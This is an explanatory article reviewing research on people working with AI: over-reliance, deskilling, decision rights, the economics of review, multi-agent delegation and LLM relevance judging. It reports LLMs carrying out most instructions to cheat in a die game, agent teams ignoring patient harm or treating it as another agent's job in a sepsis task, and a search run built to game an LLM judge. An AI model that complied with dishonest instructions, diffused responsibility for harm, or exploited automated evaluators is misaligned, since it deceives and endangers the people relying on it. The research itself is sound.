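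Checking an AI's answer is harder than it looks because the finished answer doesn't show the alternatives. Sánchez suggests that AI has helped in breast screening and colonoscopy because it marks a spot and the doctor only has to look there again. To check a diagnosis, a doctor has to repeat most of the reasoning. This would explain why GPT-4 helped the physicians who used it so little despite its own 92%, though nobody has tested the explanation.

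People don't seem to notice when they get worse at checking AI output. Tsim and Gutoreva cite research by Fernandes and colleagues in which people who relied more on generative AI caught fewer of its errors but remained just as confident. Users also overestimate their own part in the work. In conversation logs that Kewenig and colleagues cite, the model made 11% to 26% of the contributions that shaped the task's goal, more than its users realised. They also cite a study in which experienced software developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

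Some work isn't worth checking item by item. If a fraction e of the results contain an error, a checker catches a share d of those errors, and each error costs H, one check saves e × d × H on average. Suppose 4% of the letters written by an insurer's AI agent contain an error that costs €400, and a reader catches half of them. Each reading then saves €8 on average, so it is worthwhile only if it costs less than that. If errors become ten times rarer, each reading saves 80 cents, or less if the reader stops expecting errors and catches a smaller share of them. The insurer would then do better to read the letters where errors are most likely or most costly, along with a random sample to check its estimate of the error rate.

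### Do people lose skills they stop using?

People may lose the ability to check an AI's work if they rarely do that work themselves. The most discussed evidence comes from four Polish clinics that introduced an AI in late 2021 to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The clinics used the AI on some days and switched it off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

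The comparison is not randomised, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. For example, when Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, the clinics filled the free places from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in comments published by the Science Media Centre that busier or more tired doctors may have found less. The patients in the second period were also slightly younger, and more of them were men, who have more adenomas, but adjusting for age and sex did not remove the effect. The clinics with the highest detection rates at the start saw the largest falls, which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to drop back by chance.

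Another figure from the study is evidence against skill loss as the whole explanation. On days when the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the 28.4% they found before the AI was introduced. A heavier workload or a change in patients would lower detection on days with and without the AI. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed the same at about 0.06 per colonoscopy.

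In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the patients in whom a doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
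| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more with the AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group between the first and last periods, and so no sign that the doctors had lost or gained skill.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that their doctors had stopped using the AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any effect may therefore be a temporary loss of attention that ends once doctors stop using the AI completely. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the AI, which may matter because doctors who hardly used its prompts had little opportunity to become dependent on them. The trial can't rule out a moderate loss either, since the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

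van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, argue that what others call skill loss may be *skill reallocation*. A doctor who can count on the AI to spot growths may spend her attention on exposing more of the bowel wall or on deciding what to do about the growths she finds. This does harm only if nobody keeps up the skills that doctors need when the AI fails or misleads them. They recommend regular work with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues describe their own study as a source of hypotheses that trials should now test.

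Research on students suggests that how people use AI matters more than whether they use it. Kewenig and colleagues cite large field studies in which AI improved homework but lowered results in exams taken without it, and others in which people who delegated whole tasks lost understanding of the concepts. But when people practised writing cover letters with a tool that showed them good AI-written examples, they put in less effort and later wrote better letters unaided. In a survey of American health workers reported by Scientific American, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

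### Delegating dishonest acts

People may also ask a machine to do things they would not do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 experiments. In most of them, participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported, so reporting a six instead of a two earned four extra cents. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others left the reporting to software and gave it instructions in one of three ways.

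| Who reported, and how participants gave instructions | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Participants reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Software, with a rule written for each number | about 75% |
| Software, trained on example data that participants chose | about 50% |
| Software, with a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's moral discomfort with lying. Someone who writes the rule "if the roll is 2, report 6" has to face the fact that she is lying, but she can get the same money by turning a dial towards profit and letting the software misreport the roll. The figures were similar in a second study where participants could choose whether to delegate, and about half did. An insurance manager who sets claims software to maximise savings may likewise get refusals that she would have been ashamed to order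 one by one.

When participants in the die game wrote their instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they asked for no more from an LLM than from a human assistant. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, they asked for slightly more from the LLM. Human and LLM assistants differed more in how often they complied. Human assistants carried out between about 25% and 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Four LLMs carried out about 95% of these instructions in the die game and 60% in the tax game.

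The researchers then added warnings. A general reminder about fairness helped less than a sentence placed directly after the user's instructions that forbade the model to misreport die rolls under any circumstances. Such a prohibition is hard to use widely because somebody has to write one for each task. The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Newer models have long overtaken them, so the rates at which they complied are a poor guide to current systems. The effect of the dial doesn't depend on the model, because it concerns what people choose to ask for.

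### What helps

People should anchor less on an AI's answer if they have to commit to their own first. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists who looked for abnormalities in X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The method therefore reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance, so it suits cases where people accept too much of the AI's advice. The knee radiologists had also answered first, but they needed to rely on the AI more.

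Thinking first may also help people when they later work without AI. Kewenig and colleagues cite an experiment in which students who had to produce ideas before consulting an LLM did no better at the time but improved the most on a later task without the LLM.

Their own experiment, published in October 2026, tested prompts that slow people down before the AI writes anything. In it, 297 workers each wrote two briefs with GPT-5.3, one on a four-day week for city employees and one on hybrid working for a client. For the first brief, about half of them used an interface that asked for the message, the reader, the purpose and the scope, then offered choices of analysis and structure suited to the task. The rest used an ordinary chat window, as everyone did for the second brief.

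| | Extra prompts on the first brief | Ordinary chat only |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the first brief | 27.8 minutes | 16.4 minutes |
| Mental load of the first brief (1 to 10) | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Quality of instructions to the AI on the second brief (0 to 39) | 14.4 | 11.1 |
| Remembered the first topic three days later | 64.6% | 45.6% |
| Remembered the second topic three days later | 54.4% | 38.0% |

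The extra prompts improved the first brief by 0.09 points and the second by 0.07, on a scale from 1 to 4 scored by another LLM. Both differences are statistically significant but small, at 0.29 and 0.21 standard deviations. Human raters, who read 107 of the briefs, found a difference of more than 0.4 points each time. Some of this larger difference may be due to presentation, because the prompts led people to use more headings and the researchers removed the formatting only for the LLM. The memory results come from the 159 people who answered a follow-up survey.

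People who had the extra prompts rated the AI as less helpful, which is a problem for any company that decides what to build by asking its users. They spent 11 more minutes on the first brief, then gave better instructions on the second without taking longer. The experiment didn't measure whether people caught more of the AI's errors, so it suggests that such prompts help people specify work better, but doesn't yet show that they reduce over-reliance.

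Designers most often propose explanations of the AI's predictions as the remedy, but these have a poor record. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, explanations made no difference on average and seemed to help only where people also learned the right answers. According to Sánchez, a technical reason is that many explanations are approximations computed by a separate method after the prediction. They may not reflect how the system reached it, and two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. Sánchez expects more benefit from showing the system's uncertainty and the sources behind an answer, which give the user something to check.

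Training has not proved sufficient either. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases with suggestions from an LLM. Half of them received suggestions with serious errors planted in three of the cases, and they reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained comparison group, so it is unclear whether the course reduced the effect of the errors. Fernandes and colleagues found that people who knew more about AI judged their own performance less accurately. Practice on the kinds of error that a particular system makes may help more than general courses.

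Giving people a little control over an algorithm can help when they trust it too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. For example, an insurer could let its claims handlers change the software's figure by up to 5%, which is at most €360 either way on a recommendation of €7,200. This limits the damage if a handler's adjustment is wrong, but also the good she can do when the software has missed something important.

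## How do organisations divide decision rights between people and AI?

An insurer can split a decision by letting handlers change the software's figure by up to 5%, so that the software sets a range and the handler chooses within it. More often, organisations settle who looks at a case first and whose answer stands. In *Organizational Decision-Making Structures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Shrestha, Ben-Menahem and von Krogh (2019) compare ways of doing this using five features of a decision: how precisely one can specify a good option, how many options there are, how fast the organisation must decide, whether anyone must be able to explain the result, and whether the same case should always get the same answer.

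### Four structures

With *full delegation*, the AI decides alone. Carpanese, in *Contingent Views on AI Adoption in Organizational Decision Making*, gives the examples of detecting fraud and setting prices that change constantly, where a company can state exactly what it wants and a person would be too slow. This structure fails when the stated aim leaves out something that matters. Software that sets hotel prices to maximise revenue may triple them during a flood without any employee checking the new price first. The company may also be unable to explain the decision to the people affected.

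When the *AI goes first*, it cuts a large set of options down to a few, and a person chooses among those. This suits an employer with 1,000 applicants for one post. But if 20 of the applicants would be excellent and the AI's shortlist of 50 includes 12 of them, the recruiter never sees the other eight. She won't notice that the AI is missing good candidates unless the employer adds a few randomly chosen rejected applicants to her shortlist.

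When the *person goes first*, she names a few options and the AI evaluates them using more data than she could read. A building engineer might propose three ways to repair a flooded house, and software could then estimate the cost of each from thousands of past repairs. The AI can't add an option she overlooked, and its choice may reflect her prejudices. If a manager nominates only men for promotion, the AI can only choose a man, however well it ranks the nominees.

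With *pooled votes*, the person and the AI judge separately, and a rule such as a majority vote or a weighted average combines their answers. *Human-AI Ensembles* (2023) calls this a division of labour without specialisation, because both work on the same prediction. Carpanese describes a version with some specialisation at Deep Knowledge Ventures, a venture capital firm that treated an algorithm called VITAL as a member of its board. VITAL handled the quantitative data, and the human members considered matters such as ethics and reputation. Pooling duplicates the work of making a decision, and it gains little if the voters make the same mistakes. It can also leave nobody feeling responsible for the result. A vote may also carry less power than it seems to. On a board of seven that decides by majority, for example, the algorithm's vote changes the outcome only when the other six split evenly.

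Shrestha and colleagues wrote before LLMs were in common use. An LLM can work from loose written instructions, so having to specify options precisely now limits delegation less than it did, though each structure still fails in the same way.

A company can also divide a decision by stage. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm that randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters decided whom to hire in all three groups, using the interview and a standardised test. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, contrary to what professional recruiters had forecast. The AI had no right to hire anyone, but it must have influenced who got a job by changing either what applicants revealed or how recruiters judged it.

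### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior and a subordinate can each work to learn what several possible projects are worth. If the superior learns this, she picks the project she likes best. If she doesn't, she accepts the subordinate's proposal as long as their aims are reasonably close, because an uninformed choice could turn out much worse. He then has real authority, although she could overrule him.

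Let E be the chance that the superior is informed and e the chance that the subordinate is. Her favourite project is worth B to her and his is worth αB, where α is between 0 and 1 and is higher when their interests are closer. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, she can expect

E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB.

A handler who must approve 200 AI-proposed payments in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. If she can properly examine only 20 of them, a tenth of the total (E = 0.1), the AI has real authority over the other 180. Aghion and Tirole say that overload and urgency are among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates.

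A manager who also gives a subordinate formal authority loses control over which project the subordinate picks. But the subordinate then has more reason to find out which projects are good, because nobody can overrule his choice. This incentive is necessary for people who work alongside software, though not for the software itself.

### Can a better AI make people less careful?

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to an organisation that can give final authority to an employee or to an AI. The AI finds the organisation's best option with probability E, at no extra cost. The employee finds her own favourite option with probability e, which she can raise by working harder. Her favourite is worth αB to the organisation and b to her, while the AI's choice is worth only βb to her. If the party with final authority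 has found nothing, it accepts the other's proposal.

The organisation can then expect

eαB + (1 − e)EB if the employee has the last word, and

EB + (1 − E)eαB if the AI has it.

The employee increases her effort until the burden of a little more equals its benefit. That benefit is (1 − Eβ)b when she makes the final decision and (1 − E)b when the AI does. Both amounts fall as the AI improves, because her own knowledge makes a difference less often. She also works less when the AI can overrule her.

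To see the size of the effect, let B = 100, α = 0.9, β = 0.5 and b = 1, and let the cost of effort be e²/2, one of the forms Athey and colleagues use.

| How often the AI finds the best option | Employee's e, if she has the last word | Value to the organisation | Employee's e, if the AI has the last word | Value to the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 90 | 1.00 | 90 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 80 | 0.60 | 72 |
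| 80% | 0.60 | 86 | 0.20 | 84 |
| 95% | 0.53 | 92 | 0.05 | 95 |

At 40% and at 80%, the organisation would do better without an AI, because it loses more from the employee's reduced effort than it gains from the AI. At 95%, it should let the AI make the final decision. The harm is overstated in this example because effort is assumed to be easy enough that an employee without an AI always finds a good option. If the employee's effort falls only slightly as the AI improves, improving the AI helps even when its quality is low.

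Athey and colleagues conclude from this that when people's effort matters and responds strongly, an organisation may want an AI that is less reliable than it could be. It may even want one whose suggestions the employee dislikes, so that she works harder to have an alternative ready. Making the AI worse seems a wasteful way to keep someone alert. The model leaves out pay, and an employer could instead reward people for the errors they catch, or grade the answers they record before they see the AI's.

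### The recruiter experiment

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people do worse with a better AI. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide which applicants to interview for a software job, based only on mathematical ability. The applications described real people whose mathematics had been tested in an international survey, so each decision had a right answer. Recruiters received their usual hourly rate, $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

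Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work without an AI or with one that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and told them how accurate it was. The recruiters first assessed four applications alone and eight with their AI, learning after each whether they had been right. The results cover the remaining 32 applications, on which they got no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

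| AI's accuracy | Followed the AI | Correct decisions | Score from 1 to 10, counting confidence | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 7.1 | 20 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 7.4 | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 7.2 | 19 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 7.8 | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI scored slightly higher than those with the 85% AI. The difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52), and the difference on the scale that also counts confidence is borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). The evidence that recruiters with the 75% AI spent longer on each application is much clearer. Those with the 85% AI spent about as long as those with no AI, so the experiment supports the idea that a weak AI makes people take more care better than the idea that a strong one makes them careless. The weaker AI mostly benefited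 experienced recruiters.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the recruiters' instructions varied in more than the accuracy figure. They described the stronger AI as having performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and the weaker one as having performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Any of these phrases could have affected how much care people took. He expects the result on time to replicate, but not the one on accuracy.

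His main objection is that the 85% accurate AI would have done far better without the recruiters, who brought accuracy down to 74%. Judging by the share of recommendations they followed, in every 100 applications the recruiters corrected roughly 8 of the AI's 15 errors and replaced roughly 18 of its 85 correct recommendations with wrong ones. An employer with these results has more reason to ask whether recruiters should review this AI's decisions at all than to look for a worse AI.

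### When does a review pay for itself?

The calculation for the insurer's letters counted only the errors that a reader catches, but a reviewer can also spoil correct answers. Suppose an error costs an insurer €200 and a review costs €10. The reviewer fixes 60% of the AI's errors but spoils 5% of its correct answers. If p is the AI's chance of error, an average review gains

200 × [0.6p − 0.05(1 − p)] − 10 = 130p − 20.

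This is positive only if p is above 20/130, or about 15%. In general, where H is the cost of an error, c the cost of a review, f the share of errors fixed and s the share of correct answers spoiled, review pays when

p > (c/H + s) / (f + s).

Half of the insurer's 15% threshold comes from correct answers that the reviewer spoils. Even if she worked for free, the insurer should use her only where the AI is wrong more than 7.7% of the time. The recruiters who used the 85% accurate AI fixed about half of its errors and spoiled about a fifth of its correct answers. By the same reasoning, their reviews would improve accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about 30% of the time. If the insurer's reviewer puts in less effort and fixes 30% of errors instead of 60%, the threshold rises from 15% to 29%.

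An insurer should apply the rule using the AI's error rate for each group of claims rather than its overall error rate. Suppose the AI is wrong on 2% of 900 simple claims and 25% of 100 complicated ones. Reviewing all 1,000 claims would lose the insurer about €14,400, while reviewing only the complicated ones would gain it €1,250.

The formula also assigns every error the same cost. If catching an AI mistake prevents a €5,000 loss but spoiling a correct answer costs only €200, review reduces losses overall once the AI is wrong in more than about 0.7% of cases.

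To use the rule, a company needs to know what its employees add when they overrule the AI. *The Value of Man in AI and Man*, a 2026 field study of small-business lending, compares the profit on loans that officers approved with an estimate of what the AI's recommendations would have earned. Its measure of an officer's value is

100 × (profit from her decision − estimated profit from the AI's recommendation) / amount she lent.

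If a loan officer lends €100,000 and earns the bank €6,000, when the AI would have lent less and earned €4,000, she has added €2,000, or 2% of the loan. The €4,000 is hypothetical, because the bank never made the smaller loan. The calculation also assumes that both loans carry a similar risk of default, so it could overstate the officer's contribution if the smaller loan would have been easier to repay. A lender could track this figure for each type of loan and let officers keep the final decision only where they add value.

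### When AI agents delegate to one another

AI agents also hand work to other agents. An agent handling an insurance claim might ask a second agent to value the damage, which might ask a third to look up the price of kitchen cabinets. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, argues that besides dividing the task, the delegating agent has to settle who has authority, who answers for the result, and how each party can know that the other is reliable.

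How strict these arrangements should be depends largely on whether someone can check the result and undo it. An agent can safely delegate drafting a letter under loose supervision, since a person can read the draft and discard it, but sending a payment needs tighter limits. For work that is hard to check, Tomašev and colleagues propose splitting the task further until each piece has a pass-or-fail test. They accept that these measures add overhead, and that short, low-stakes tasks may be more efficient to do directly.

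Permissions should shrink as work moves down the chain. The agent that looks up cabinet prices needs the list of damaged items, but not the claimant's bank details or access to the payment system. For sensitive actions, an agent would get access only for the duration of the task, and in some cases only after a person approves it. These restrictions limit the damage an outsider can do by tricking or taking over one agent.

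Long chains of delegation also risk losing sight of the original purpose, because each agent may carry out any request that breaks no explicit rule without checking whether it still serves that purpose. If each of five handovers has a 95% chance of preserving the purpose, the chance that all five do is only 77%. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question ambiguous requests, be answerable for the work they pass on, and forward signed records of what they checked. At set points in the chain, an agent would have to either accept liability for everything further down or stop and get new authorisation from a person. Who could be held legally responsible is a separate question.

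The framework is a proposal not backed by an experiment, and every piece can pass its own test while the whole does harm. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports failures of this kind. The researchers asked either one AI agent or a team of nine to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. In the team, a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model.

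The instructions set two goals that no software could meet at once: catch at least 95% of sepsis cases, and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice, and teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two.

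A more capable model doesn't reliably have a larger gap, though. In a second task, where the agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A company can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent or from one task.

Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the gap in the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. Agents in teams tested the finished software on real data less often. When they noticed patients coming to harm, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as another agent's job. The researchers tried several changes to the team. The table shows the improvement in sepsis cases caught over the ordinary team, averaged across models. It also shows how much of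 that improvement remains after accounting for whether any agent tested the software, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Improvement, in percentage points | Improvement not explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent instead of a team | 24 | 4 |
| Group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Safety lead and safety document | 32 | 12 |

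The manager made one of the eight programmers the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to change any file. Naming a lead worked mainly by getting someone to test the software and fix it. The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing the work, seems instead to have made agents more cautious within their own parts. Using both the lead and the document was the most reliable arrangement. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when they were told to consider the whole system. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help either.

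The evidence for this explanation is weaker in the recommender task, where only one model showed testing, noticing and fixing consistently accounting for part of the gap. The researchers also used another AI to label the agents' behaviour. It had access to the outcome of each run, which may have biased its labels even though it was instructed to rely on quotations. All five models were from Anthropic, and newer ones have since surpassed them.

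Higher safety scores in these tasks also came with worse results on the business goal. The single agent treated more patients and spent more money, so it wasn't necessarily better at diagnosing sepsis, though most hospitals would prefer the extra treatment and spending to missing fatal cases. A company that names a safety lead for its agents should expect worse results on some of its other targets, and has to decide in advance how much worse it will accept.

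## Can AI judge which documents are relevant to a search?

To decide an insurance claim, someone first has to find the documents that bear on it. In a large archive, people use a search engine for this, and they can only tell whether it works well if they know which documents it should have found. A *relevance judgement* is a decision on whether, or how far, a document bears on a stated need. People used to make nearly all of these judgements, but Microsoft's Bing has used LLMs for them since late 2022, as Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) note in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*.

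Researchers disagree about whether AI can replace people in judging relevance. When search engines differ widely in quality, AI judges rank them almost as human judges do. AI judges are less reliable at telling the best engines apart, and they are not a fair test when an engine uses the same AI to choose its results.

### How researchers test a search engine

The best-known tests take place at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since 1992. A typical test has five steps:

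1. The organisers choose a fixed collection of documents and a set of *topics*, each describing something a person might want to know.
2. Each team runs its search engine on every topic and submits the ranked results, which together make up a *run*.
3. The organisers put the highest-ranked documents from the runs into a *pool*.
4. Human assessors read the pooled documents and grade each one, for example from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). Documents that nobody has graded count as irrelevant.
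5. The organisers score each run against the grades and rank the runs.

Pooling means assessors don't have to read the whole collection, but they still have a lot to read. At TREC-8, in 1999, 129 systems and 50 topics produced more than 86,000 documents to grade, as Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023) report in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*. Grading them took over 700 hours, about half a minute per document, and cost about $15,000.

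A common score is nDCG, which rewards an engine for putting the best documents first. One version divides the grade of the result in place i by log₂(i + 1) and adds these up:

DCG = Σ gradeᵢ / log₂(i + 1).

Dividing an engine's DCG by the highest DCG possible for the topic gives nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose only two documents are relevant, with grades 3 and 2, and an engine returns them in first and third place. Its DCG is 3 + 2/2 = 4. Returning them in first and second place would give the highest possible DCG, 3 + 2/1.58 = 4.26, so the engine's nDCG is 4/4.26 = 0.94.

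To compare a ranking based on AI grades with one based on human grades, researchers use *Kendall's tau*. It looks at every pair of engines and checks whether the two rankings put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

Suppose people rank four search engines A, B, C, D and the AI ranks them B, A, C, D. The rankings agree on the order of five of the six pairs and disagree only on A and B, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, completely reversed ones give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

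Two people who grade the same documents often disagree. A common measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Faggioli and colleagues cite a comparison of two sets of human judgements with a kappa of only 0.52. In another such comparison, however, the search engine rankings based on each set of judgements had a tau of 0.90. The researchers found a similar pattern when they had GPT-3.5 grade 10,828 passages that TREC assessors had graded in 2021. The AI and the assessors agreed on whether a passage was relevant 70% of the time, when chance would give 59%, so kappa was 0.26. But the rankings of the 63 runs based on the AI's grades and the assessors' grades had a tau of 0.86, and the same run came first in both.

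AI and human judges can rank search engines so similarly because each engine's score averages over many documents and topics, so mistakes that affect all engines alike mostly cancel out. Much of the dispute is about whether AI judges make mistakes that favour one kind of engine, which averaging doesn't remove.

### The case against full automation

Each AI judgement cost about one cent, against 25 cents for a human judgement in a comparable project, but Faggioli and colleagues still opposed leaving the work entirely to AI. They gave their reasons to a wider audience in 2024, in Communications of the ACM's *Who Determines What Is Relevant?*

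An LLM judge is likely to score search engines higher if they use the same or a similar LLM, which would distort any comparison between engines. The problem could grow as LLMs write more of the web and new LLMs are trained on that text. Their relevance judgments might then converge on a standard that makes little sense to the people searching.

The column also questions how well LLMs judge relevance. A page recommending lemons as a cancer cure is on topic for someone who asks whether lemons cure cancer, but a search engine shouldn't return it as an answer. An LLM might miss the falsehood, or it might reproduce biases against groups that are poorly represented in its training data. The column acknowledges that people also find facts hard to check, and it doesn't measure how often people or LLMs make these mistakes.

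Another objection, made most clearly in the 2023 paper, is that "LLMs are not people". Search engines exist to help people find things out, and only the person searching can tell which results were useful.

According to the column, no technical solution can overcome these problems. That seems too strong for factual errors and bias, because better models could make fewer such mistakes and tests could measure the improvement. The claim is more plausible for the objection that relevance depends on the person searching, which would apply even to a perfect model.

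The 2023 paper also gives arguments for using LLMs to judge relevance. An LLM doesn't get tired or bored, and the documents it has already read needn't affect how it grades the next one. It can read many languages, and it costs so little that researchers could build far larger tests and create them for fields that have none.

Rather than choose between people and AI, Faggioli and colleagues propose a spectrum with four levels.

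| Level | What people do | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | Judge every document | Nothing, though simple software may highlight words or group similar documents |
| Model in the loop | Judge documents with the AI's help, or judge only those they are better at | Summarises documents, or judges those it is better at |
| Human in the loop | Accept or reject the AI's judgements, or choose between those of two AIs | Judges each document and may explain why |
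| Full automation | Nothing | Judges every document |

Most contributors to the 2023 paper favoured research on the two middle levels. The paper calls AI assistance the most credible option but the least explored. Both levels risk incomplete summaries and over-reliance on AI.

### People and AI at TREC 2024

Upadhyay and colleagues compared several of these levels during a real TREC test. Teams submitted 77 runs, each listing 100 passages for each of 301 queries, and the researchers obtained relevance judgements in four ways:

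- Human assessors graded the passages in the usual way.
- An AI tool called UMBRELA chose which passages the assessors would grade.
- Assessors revised grades that UMBRELA had given.
- UMBRELA graded everything.

UMBRELA is a freely available reconstruction of Bing's method, which gives an LLM a query, a passage and a description of each grade. The ranking based on its grades alone had a tau of 0.89 with the fully human ranking, which means the two rankings ordered about one pair of runs in 18 differently. Neither way of combining people and AI gave a ranking noticeably closer to the human one. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that AI judgements can replace human ones for comparing runs, and that adding people brings no obvious benefit.

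The evidence for replacing people with AI is stronger than the evidence that adding people to the AI's judging process is useless. If two sets of human judgements typically give a tau of about 0.90, a tau of 0.89 left almost no room for improvement. People may have corrected many individual grades without changing the order of the runs. The assessors applied stricter criteria than UMBRELA, so at least some of their grades were consistently lower.

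AI judges also have an advantage not included in the comparison, which is that they could cheaply judge all 301 queries, whereas people judged only 27. If the queries are similar in kind, judging all of them would reduce the random error in a run's average score by a factor of √(301/27), or about 3.3, but it would not reduce a bias towards certain engines.

### Telling the best engines apart

Clarke and Dietz (2024), two of Faggioli's co-authors, replied in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (last revised January 2026). They point out that very poor runs are easy to identify, which raises tau for the whole field. Researchers usually want to know whether a new engine beats the best existing ones, so agreement near the top matters more. Among the 20 runs that people ranked highest, tau was only 0.51, so people and the AI disagreed about which run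 was better in about a quarter of the pairs.

The AI and human rankings differed most on a run that Clarke's team had built to exploit AI judging. UMBRELA's grades placed it 5th, but the human grades placed it 28th. To build the run, the team collected the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary runs and had GPT-4o grade them. It then had an LLM compare the best ones in pairs, and ranked the documents mainly by the results. The team didn't need to know exactly how the official judge worked, since a similar model with a similar prompt was enough.

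Even without such runs, we should expect less agreement about the best engines, because the differences between them are small. Two human assessors would presumably also agree less about the top 20 than about the whole field, but Clarke and Dietz don't report how much less. They also acknowledge that some of the disagreement could be chance, since people judged only 27 queries.

The next year's results look better for AI. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that several LLMs, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the documents together. Across 46 runs on 22 topics, people and the AI judges put the same two runs first and second, and the same 20 in the top 20. Based on the published nDCG scores for the first 30 results, the tau between the human and AI rankings is 0.81 among those 20 runs, but still only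 0.51 among the top ten.

These figures aren't directly comparable with those of 2024. There were fewer runs in total, so the top 20 covered a wider range of quality and were easier to rank. The assessors and the LLMs also worked from the same list of subtopics, which GPT models had drafted and people had then edited. Sharing the list probably brought their grades closer together.

AI grades for individual documents still often differed from the assessors' grades. Teams could also submit their own AI judgements, and the best of these matched the assessors' grades on only 30% to 34% of documents, on a scale from 0 to 4. An organisation comparing search engines can tolerate these errors if they cancel out, but a single wrong judgement could cause a claims handler to miss the one document she needs.

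Whether AI and human judgements rank search systems similarly can also depend on the score used. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) describes earlier tests in which the rankings were similar by nDCG, but not by the share of the first ten results that were relevant. This might be because nDCG gives partial credit for partly relevant documents, while the other score depends heavily on where the judge draws the line between relevant and irrelevant.

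### What happens when engines use the judge

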